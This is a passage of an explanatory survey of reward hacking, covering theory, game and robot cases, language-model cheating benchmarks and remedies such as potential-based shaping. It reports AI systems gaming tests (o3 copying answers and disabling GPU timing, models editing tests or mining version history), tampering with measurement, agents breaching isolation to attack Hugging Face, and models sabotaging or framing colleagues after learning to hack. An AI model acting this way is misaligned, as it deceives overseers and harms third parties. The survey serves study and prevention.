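An untrained robot that acts at random starts in the middle of the square. The proxy rises fastest in the direction two units right for every unit up. Moving that way also raises the true return, because the extra desk searches outweigh the extra raids.

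| Point on the path | $x$ | $y$ | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, in the middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Right-hand edge | 1 | 0.75 | 1.375 | −0.125 |
| Top right corner | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

At the right-hand edge, the robot already searches the desks on every visit to the office. The only way left to raise the proxy is to raid the fridge more often, which moves the policy up the edge. The true return then falls and ends below where it started. The best policy, always searching and never raiding, is in the bottom right corner, with a true return of 1.

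In larger problems the polytope has many more faces. The path turns each time it meets a new one, and any turn can make the true return start to fall. According to Karwowski and colleagues, this happens only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. In the example, these angles are about 83 and 27 degrees. If a can from the fridge were truly worth half a point, the first angle would be about 13 degrees and the true return would rise all the way to the corner.

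Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path. In the square, it is 1.12 before the edge and 0.5 after it. Late training therefore adds little proxy reward for each change in behaviour, and it is also when a decline is most likely. They use this result to decide when to stop training early, a remedy that a later section covers.

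They then tested how often the decline happens. They generated grid worlds, branching trees and random environments with up to 512 states, and drew pairs of random rewards for them. They treated one reward in each pair as the true one and used mixtures of the two as proxies. The true return rose and then dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 data points.

That percentage counts drops of any size, and it comes from randomly chosen rewards, so it doesn't estimate the rate in real projects. The comparisons between environments are more informative. Drops were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and slightly larger when the agent gave more weight to the future. With a closer proxy, the true reward also tended to peak later in training. The number of states made no detectable difference, so these experiments give no reason to expect the problem to fade in larger environments.

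### Nine flawed rewards

The results for random rewards don't show what happens with rewards that a designer might plausibly write. The main early experiments on this are in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). They used four environments: simulated traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these environments and sorted them into three kinds.

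A reward has a weighting error when it counts the right things in the wrong proportions, such as a traffic reward that penalises hard acceleration too lightly given the emissions it causes. It has an ontological error when it uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time. It has a scope error when it measures the right quantity over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

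Pan and colleagues trained neural networks on each proxy, varying the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. They checked whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weighting | Yes | Yes |
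| Traffic | Uses speed in place of commuting time | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Weighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontology | No | No |
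| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontology | Yes | No |

Only one of the four proxies with weighting errors led to a fall in the true reward, compared with four of the other five. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the geometry, since a proxy that measures the right things will often point in roughly the same direction as the true reward.

In the best-known case, the reward is the average speed of all the cars, used as a proxy for commuting time. The policy controls a car on a ramp that has to merge onto a busy highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars on the highway travel at 30 metres per second if nobody merges and at 25 if somebody does. If the twentieth car merges, the average speed is 25. If it stays on the ramp, the average is 19 × 30 / 20 =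 28.5, so stopping earns more reward even though that car never completes its commute. This also explains the blocked on-ramps in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments.

Two of the five failures are less clear, because they depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the COVID simulation, the larger networks tightened restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political damage from acting before the public can see an emergency. With insulin, the larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more of the drug, and the true reward was based on the patient's expected cost. Pan and colleagues assume that an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Many patients would choose the safer treatment even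 if it cost more. Laidlaw and colleagues instead treated saving money as the proxy reward.

Network size is only a rough measure of an agent's ability, so Pan and colleagues varied three other things:

- Training time, in Riverraid. With the proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training went on, although larger networks had not hacked this proxy.
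- Precision of control, in traffic. They rounded the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same.
- Quality of information, in the COVID simulation. More testing showed the agent more of the epidemic. The true reward fell slightly, again with no clear change in the proxy.

The training-time result matches the geometric account most closely. In the other two tests, the agents gained little or no proxy reward, so those tests don't show agents trading true reward for proxy reward.

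In four of the nine cases, the true reward fell abruptly at a certain network size, as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these jumps phase transitions. A likely reason is that merging and stopping are separate strategies and compromises between them work poorly, since a car that creeps onto the highway slows everyone down. Once a network can find the stopping strategy, and stopping earns more reward in training, the policy would switch to it completely.

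Such jumps matter because a designer who tested only small networks would see a healthy trend and no warning. But the evidence that the changes are abrupt is thin. Pan and colleagues trained between 10 and 23 policies for each task in which they later tried to detect hacking, and with so few points, a steep slope can look like a jump.

In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and true rewards were still positively correlated on the fully trained policy's behaviour, though less strongly than early in training. As in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, a positive correlation did not prevent hacking.

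### Do more capable agents hack more?

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as models grew, but the opposite happened in one of their cases, Riverraid. They rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. In the same year, Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The true reward peaked after nearly the same amount of optimisation for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same.

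There is also a general argument against the prediction. A more capable agent is better at finding loopholes, but it may also understand the intended task better and can more often do it properly. This argument hardly applies to the merging car, whose network learned everything it knew from the proxy. It is stronger for a language model, which has learned a great deal about what people want before reinforcement learning begins.

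Newer evidence on coding agents supports part of this argument. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures hacking as the gap between an agent's pass rates on tests it can see and on hidden tests of the same specification. Stronger models had smaller gaps, although none reached zero. The smaller gaps probably reflect greater competence in part, because a weak model may fail the hidden tests without having exploited anything. Letting the same agent search for longer did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often grew worse.

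More optimisation can mean a better agent or a longer search. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that hacking depends on how hard the honest solution is compared with the exploit, and on how well the agent can search. Greater skill can make the honest solution easier, while a longer search gives the agent more chances to find an exploit.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that an agent will do what its designers want just because it understands what they want. The agent in the paper knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest proxy reward, which depends only on outcomes. It could know exactly what its designers wanted and still choose the same policy, because it compares policies only by their proxy reward.

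Under certain conditions, a highly capable agent that optimises a proxy reward provably does catastrophically badly unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. An incompetent agent is safe in this model. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network simply falls over. Limiting the agent's ability by the right amount gives better results than either leaving it highly capable or making it incompetent.

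The theorem assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that the agent maximises it perfectly. In practice, designers can revise a reward when they see it fail. Training also stops well short of the maximum, so what an agent has learned beforehand can still affect its final behaviour. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight language models learned to exploit a flawed reward during reinforcement learning. Others learned to do so within 100 training steps after fine-tuning that primed them to hack, but Llama 3.1 8B never did.

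## Reward hacking in games and robots

Many of the documented cases of reward hacking come from games, which take little compute to simulate and already have a score that can serve as the reward. But game designers wrote those scores for people, who usually understand a game's aim without earning points for every step towards it. Dharna and colleagues collected accounts of such cases, many from the researchers who ran the experiments.

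### Points that keep coming back

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on the score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat knocks them over, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them just as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

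That was also more than a boat could score by completing the course normally. DeepMind (2020) describes the target points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps towards a goal, and notes that they changed which policy was optimal. A later section explains which shaping rewards avoid this. OpenAI reported no fix but suggested three: imitating human players, asking people to rate the agent's races, and learning from many similar games what usually matters in a race. The last could backfire, because an agent might learn from games that driving off the road carries little penalty and then do so where it is dangerous.

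Agents found a similar source of repeated reward in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, such as a soldier, and the team has to defeat an army run by the game's built-in AI. The designers, Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues, rewarded damage as well as victory so that agents would get frequent feedback. According to *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), the reward is one point for each health or shield point removed from the enemy, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. The benchmark then scales the total so that it should not exceed 20.

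Units of the Protoss race have shields that recover if nobody attacks them for a while. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to kill these units and instead repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again.

A Protoss unit called a Stalker has 80 health points and 80 shield points, according to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022). Under the formula, defeating a lone Stalker earns 160 points for damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the win, and the total of 370 scales to 20. Each time the Stalker's shield refills, the agents can earn another 80 points, or 4.3 after scaling. Three refills are worth 240 points, more than the 210 for the kill and the win together. The agents can still win afterwards, and the delay reduces their return only through discounting.

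Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched this exploit, but do not explain how. Michalski and colleagues describe a reward that still gives points for shield damage and warn that regeneration can push the total above 20. The patch may therefore have left some of the incentive in place.

### Rewards for novelty

In Pokémon Red, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it defeats a gym leader and earns a badge, so Peter Whidden tried rewarding novelty. His program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward because it depends on the agent's own experience rather than on success at the task.

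The agent soon left its starting room and went outdoors, as Whidden had hoped, but then it stayed in one part of the first town. He found that the area had animated water and flowers, and characters walking around, which can supply new screens almost without end. If ten things move independently and each has four positions, they produce 4¹⁰, or about a million, different screens. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

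This is known as the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that stays in front of a television showing random static because every frame is new. Dharna and colleagues point out that the Pokémon trap needed random animation, a reward for novelty and an agent that received raw pixels. An agent told only that flowers were present would have had no reason to stay, although it might have found other ways to vary its input. A high enough threshold would also exclude a new room that looks much like an old one.

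Another approach is to reduce the reward for repeated events. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) did this in the dungeon game NetHack. They had a language model choose the better message in many pairs of game messages, and trained an intrinsic reward on its choices. They then divided the reward for each message by $N^\beta$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has seen that message in the current game and β sets how fast the reward shrinks. With β = 1, a thousand appearances of a message earn about 7.5 times as much as the first, instead of a thousand times as much. This discourages an agent from fixating on one object. But it would not have solved Whidden's problem, because his program counted each new arrangement of flowers and water as a different screen.

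### Success signals without success

Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the StarCraft benchmark, describes experiments without the extra points for damage. The agents' reward rose during training, and the researchers thought the teams were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the units running out of the area where the agents controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought quite well. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

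Dharna and colleagues say this happened after the shield patch, while Foerster remembers it from the first experiments. Either way, rewarding only the win, as Sutton and Barto recommend for chess, did not prevent the hack.

One of the NetHack tasks is to find the Oracle, a character several levels down. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the Oracle and nothing otherwise. Earlier methods had made no meaningful progress without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues combined this reward with their intrinsic reward and reached a success rate of about 30%, though Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%.

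The recorded games showed that the agent stayed on the first level instead of descending to the Oracle. It looked for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. This made its character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle. The task's success check relied on how the monster was displayed, so the agent received its 50 points.

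Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". Their intrinsic reward alone mostly led to sensible play, but combining it with the task reward caused the problem. They suspected that the intrinsic reward had also made the agent explore well enough to find a rare rule of the game. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) still includes the task, while noting that agents can hack it.

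Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI met a similar problem in Minecraft. They first trained a model to imitate videos of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make tools. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory too early, a glitch makes the item appear in the inventory without being made. The player can't use the item, but the reward counted it as obtained. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table this way and then had no real table to make a pickaxe on.

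A model trained further on the opening minutes of human games avoided the trap. The researchers think this is because it already tended to make tables properly, and real tables lead to more valuable items. They had changed the starting policy but not the reward or the game.

### Who was hacking the NetHack score?

To win NetHack, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back out. Agents win too rarely to learn from winning alone, so researchers often train them on the game score, which increases when they kill monsters, collect gold or go deeper. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters there.

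*Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), written by the competition's organisers, gives a somewhat different account. The competition ranked entries by ascensions, then by median score. None of the 631 submissions came close to ascending, so the median score decided the winner. The best entry had a median of 5,300 points, while a player needs at least 12,200 to ascend and human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million.

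The organisers also made every agent play both weak characters, such as the Tourist, and strong ones. To raise the median, competitors had to keep the weak characters from dying early. Some confined their agents to the top levels, and others ended games once the score passed a certain point. The organisers discovered this by checking which levels the agents visited and how they died. Many agents starved, probably because an agent that doesn't explore runs out of food.

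The top three entries were hand-written programs, not reinforcement learning agents. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) explains that the winner, AutoAscend, followed a rule of staying on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then descending quickly. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) examined 3,402 of AutoAscend's games and found that it either went deep quickly or spent a very long time on the first level and avoided going further before the game ended.

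People had adapted the strategy in these programs to the score. When Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent on the score alone, it hurried down the dungeon instead of camping, to get the points for new levels and gold, and risked meeting monsters it was too weak to fight. Building up strength before descending is also reasonable play, so an early stay on the first level is clear evidence of a hack only if the agent never moves on.

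Some researchers now report a second measure beside the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses one from the BALROG benchmark, which draws on human games to estimate how likely a player is to ascend, given their dungeon level and experience level. This measure would also become a proxy reward if an agent were trained on it, and the agent might raise it by rushing to a deep dungeon level and dying there.

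### Robots and a fusion reactor

Reward hacking can also occur when human judgement replaces a written score. Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short video clips, all shown from the same camera angle, and chose the one in which the hand came closer to grasping the object. The algorithm inferred a reward from their choices. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding it. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, which solved this particular problem.

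The agent could learn this without knowing anything about the viewers. If the claw happens to cover the object in one clip, people may prefer that clip, and training then makes the movement more common. More comparisons from the same camera would have repeated the error.

Another case arose when Michael Dennis and colleagues tried a training method called PAIRED on robot control. A program changes the resistance of a robot's joints while two agents practise, and its reward is the gap between their scores. This reward is meant to produce tasks that one agent can do and the other still has to learn. Instead, the program seemed to detect which agent was practising, and it made the task easier for one and much harder for the other. Training failed, and the researchers never fully established how the program distinguished the agents.

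Rewards for movement have a longer history of such failures. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and selected them for the horizontal speed of their centre of mass. They became tall and rigid and fell over instead of learning to walk. A reinforcement learning experiment in 2019 produced similar bodies.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) planted faults in simulated robots. One fault imitates a failing motion sensor on a legged robot. If the robot is moving fast enough and its contact forces exceed 400, it receives a bonus of ten times the force, so even the smallest bonus is about 4,000 points. A standard learner trained with this bonus did worse on the original reward than one trained without it.

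In another of these simulations, the robot can take over its own reward by holding down a button. It rarely discovers this through random movement, and usually learns it in training only when its target happens to lie in the button's area. Because the faults are planted, researchers can compare the results with those from a fault-free version of the same task, a comparison that anecdotes usually lack. These experiments don't show how often engineers leave such faults in by accident.

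All of these robots were simulated. A similar case on real hardware involved a tokamak, a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold hot plasma in place. Martin Riedmiller and colleagues at DeepMind worked with physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center to train a neural network to control the coils. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. But it did so partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine.

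The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, because they feared it would eventually break the reactor. The team removed those coils from the agent's actions and retrained it, and the new policy controlled the plasma without the strain. Human engineers knew to avoid those coils, so nobody had thought to write the rule down.

### Was the reward at fault, or the environment?

Dharna and colleagues file the shield cycle under flawed rewards and the flight from the control area under flawed environments. They add that the second case would have counted as a flawed reward if the designers had penalised the agents for leaving instead of changing the boundary. The shield case could switch categories too, since the designers could have stopped shields from regenerating and left the reward alone. The same is true of other cases:

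| Exploit | Possible repair to the reward | Possible repair to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Circling in CoastRunners | Reward progress around the course | Stop targets from reappearing |
| Letting shields recover in StarCraft | Pay for each shield point only once | Stop shields from regenerating |
| Leaving the control area in StarCraft | Penalise leaving | Stop the built-in AI from taking over (used) |
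| Staying by the flowers in Pokémon | Raise the novelty threshold (used) | Freeze the animations |
| Hallucinating the Oracle in NetHack | Check the character's true identity | Remove hallucination from the game |

Some repairs change both the environment and the reward. When hide-and-seek agents ran away across an endless playing field, the researchers added walls and penalised leaving the area. A later section covers this experiment.

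Taxonomies classify the claw differently. Dharna and colleagues put it under flawed rewards, because the reward came from human judgements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists "camera-angle hacks" at the environment level, along with interference with tests and logs. The fix changed the picture that people judged, which is consistent with either classification.

The choice of repair still matters in practice. Removing shield regeneration would make the training battles less like real StarCraft, and a policy trained in them might do worse in the full game. A better reward can carry over to other environments, but patching a simulator's boundary helps only in that simulator. With physical machines, designers often can't change the environment. The tokamak team could not make the coils immune to strain, so they restricted what the agent could do.

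### How often does it happen?

Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and wrote directly to some researchers who might have one. They published 26 stories. The collection can't show how often reward hacking happens, because nobody knows how many other training runs the contributors carried out or how many of those went as planned.

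The collection also leaves out hacks that nobody noticed. If Foerster's colleagues had looked only at the rising reward, they might have reported that their agents had learned to fight. To estimate how often reward hacking occurs, researchers would need to take a representative set of training runs, including uneventful ones, and check each against the true reward. Pan and colleagues did check all nine of their proxies, but they had designed those proxies to be flawed.

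Details can also change in retelling. Dharna and colleagues describe CoastRunners as an Atari game, but OpenAI trained its agent on a web game. That error doesn't affect the lesson, but the NetHack story needs a larger correction because the best-documented camping came from a hand-written program.

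## Reward hacking by language models trained with reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a large amount of human writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. In this training, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and whatever the model writes next is the action.

To fix a bug in a large program, a model has to read files and run commands. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how it does this through a harness, which is ordinary software that sends the model the task. If the model replies with commands, the harness runs them, adds their output to the model's input and prompts it again. The attempt ends when a reply contains no commands. The developer then scores the result and uses that score as the reward.

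### Tests, judges and reward models

Programming tasks usually come with tests. Developers take an already fixed bug from a public project, restore the project to its state before the fix, and check the model's work with tests that fail while the bug remains. Passing these tests is a proxy for fixing the bug. A model with access to the tests may delete or rewrite them. It may also make the program exit early with a success code, or recognise the test inputs and return stored answers. If the project's version history still contains the fix, the model can copy it.

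Essays and research reports have no such tests, so developers may ask a second language model to judge them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a model can then learn to convince the judge instead of doing what the user wants. For example, if the judge doesn't check, a model can earn credit by falsely stating that it has finished all the work.

The score can also come from a reward model trained on human comparisons, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If the raters tended to prefer long answers, the language model can get a higher score by padding its answers.

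### A GPU program that copied the answer

The organisation METR tests what advanced AI models can do and what risks they pose. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The scoring program worked out the correct answer, ran o3's kernel on the same input, compared the two answers and measured the time taken.

During the test, o3's kernel searched the running scoring program for the correct answer and returned it without calculating anything. It also switched off the step that makes the clock wait for the GPU to finish, so it appeared almost infinitely fast as well as correct. Switching off that step was also reward tampering, because it altered the measurement itself. Outside the test, the code fell back on a real kernel, so a user would have got none of the measured speed.

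In another case, o3 changed what "equal" meant for its output, so that any comparison with the correct answer came out true.

### How often models cheat

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, occurring in roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked every time. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, though those tasks may also have been harder. METR knew of only one comparable case among its human testers, who could earn money for high scores, but they also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

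These runs were tests rather than training, so o3 received no reward for its scores. METR interprets the cheating as a habit that earned reward in training and carried over to similar tasks.

The 0.7% is probably too low, because METR had another model flag suspicious runs and may have missed some. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by changing tests to contradict the written instructions, so that nobody could pass honestly. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. The researchers told models to put the instructions first and leave the tests alone, and counted every pass as cheating.

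OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of these tasks when they came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large projects, but on only 2.9% when they came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. In another version, two tests contradicted each other, so that one might require f(2) to be 4 and the other 5. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks in this version. A model can pass both tests by writing a function that counts how often it has been called and changes its answer accordingly. Claude models mostly edited the tests instead.

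Small changes to the set-up made a large difference on the tasks with contradictory tests:

| Change | GPT-5's cheating rate | o3's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to stop and explain if a test is wrong (LiveCodeBench) | 92% → 1% | Over 85% → 33% |
| Let the model end the task by asking for human help (SWE-bench) | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% |

Asking for help reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. Allowing several attempts, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate on SWE-bench from 33% to 38%. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. These figures don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution.

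Gui's study, from November 2026, used newer models and tasks that do have honest solutions. It gave nine models 20 tasks from three large software projects and ran each task three times. Gui removed later fixes from the version history, blocked the network and let the models read files but not change them. Nearly every model still went looking for the answer. The models usually began honestly, and when they got stuck they searched the version history, then its internal storage and finally the rest of the disk. No model did this on two of the tasks, which were to correct an email address and to supply a missing file-type label.

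On the ten tasks from the ffmpeg and LLVM projects, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched in nine. Kimi K2.7 Code and Claude Opus 4.8 each searched in one, the same build failure, for which Gui considers it normal to inspect the installed packages. Claude Opus 4.8 did not search in any other of the 20 tasks. Gui did not test any GPT models.

Gui chose these tasks because they were hard enough to provoke cheating, and counted some actions that could be innocent, such as listing system folders. The study records which kinds of search occurred rather than the share of runs with cheating, so its results can't be compared directly with METR's percentages.

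Gui argues that models learned the habit in training environments that leaked the answers. Leaked answers can help a model succeed. Gui cites an analysis by the software company Cursor, which found that one leading model had copied the existing fix in most of its successful solutions. But Gui did not compare models trained with and without such leaks.

### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

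In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to reward hack could make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They told a model about several hacks, either in its instructions or by training it on invented articles. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, where those hacks worked. Models that learned to hack went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious people and pretend to share their developers' aims. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe this design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and repeated it at the UK AI Security Institute.

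According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three measures worked against the spread: preventing the hacking, giving the model more varied safety training, and telling it during training that hacking was acceptable, which is known as inoculation prompting. One version of the prompt, printed in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), includes the sentence "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case." With such a prompt, the model still learns to hack, but its other behaviour stays much the same.

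A possible explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to do bad things may come to behave badly in general. If the developer has said that hacking is welcome, hacking is no longer a sign of bad character.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Golechha and colleagues trained four open models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. The models usually learned to hack, but hacking did not consistently lead to other misbehaviour. In one test, the model is a trading assistant that will gain influence if a human colleague is caught breaking the rules. One version of Olmo 32B framed the colleague 27% of the time, but misbehaved only 1% to 7% of the time on the other three tests. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit, although the researchers tried it on only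 one model, with one run for each prompt.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a result closer to Anthropic's. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, using five runs per condition. Misalignment, averaged across ten measures, increased only in models that learned to hack. With inoculation prompts, the models hacked but scored about as well on these measures as models that never learned to.

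Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same message before reinforcement learning, with about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as acceptable. The models spoke favourably of hacking afterwards, even when challenged. But once they learned to hack, their misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models that learned to hack without being trained on the documents. The documents had already raised misalignment on one test before reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out. The models' stated opinions of hacking therefore poorly predicted how reinforcement learning would change them.

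The two replications used different models, tasks and training settings, which may explain why they disagree about inoculation. In their inoculation runs, Golechha and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its starting policy, and they had seen less spread with that penalty. They also suspect that open models associate cheating with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does.

Inoculation can also limit the hacking itself to training. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models nearly always exploited a loophole when the training prompt described it, but almost never did after the researchers removed the description. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it, so a model that behaves well without the prompt may still be misaligned.

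### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the evaluation. They had found a way to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their method. They seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal answers.

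Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer. As in ImpossibleBench, agents looked for another way to pass when they couldn't succeed honestly, but here they also attacked a company unrelated to their tasks.

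The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records. They could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

### Models that know the behaviour is unwanted

Unlike the boat-racing agent in CoastRunners, a language model can often identify a hack as something its designers did not want. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the GPU task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it consistently answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

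METR also tried adding instructions to another task, such as telling o3 not to cheat, but o3 still planned to hack in most runs, including 14 of 20 in which the prompt said the work would help scientists. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports a similar case from a later METR study, in which an Anthropic agent used a workaround after a programmer told it not to. In the July incident, METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway.

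In contrast to these failures, the strict prompt in ImpossibleBench nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks. That prompt let the model stop and report the faulty test instead of cheating, whereas a model told only not to cheat still has a hard task and no other way to finish it. The models and tasks also differed, so the wording may not fully explain the difference in results.

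As in Marklund and colleagues' model of a capable agent, this knowledge does not change the reward. A hacked solution that passes the tests receives the same reward as a legitimate one.

Language models often write out their plans, which gives people evidence that game agents don't. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) cites a benchmark in which AI judges caught 62% of hacks when they could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when they saw only its actions, with false alarms on 5% of honest runs. But the reasoning isn't always reliable. Some models that Golechha and colleagues trained wrote as though they were solving the problem honestly, then submitted a hack.

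## Ways to prevent reward hacking

No remedy works against every kind of reward hacking. Some remedies make one part of the reward safe, and others limit how far training can go wrong. Most also require the designer to know something about how the proxy relates to the true reward.

### Bonuses that an agent can't farm

The points in CoastRunners were a bonus for steps towards a goal, and the agent found a way to repeat the same steps forever. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

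*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move loses the agent 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the agent also gets a bonus of 3 for each move forward, a forward move earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. Without discounting, enough round trips earn more than reaching the goal.

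Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add a bonus without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. If the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move still earns 2, but a backward move now costs 4. A round trip loses 2 points, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus.

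The factor γ makes this work with discounting too. Take γ = 0.9 and a loop from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 and back. The first step adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The second adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which counts for −9 because it comes one step later. The loop adds nothing. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, the potentials in between cancel in the same way:

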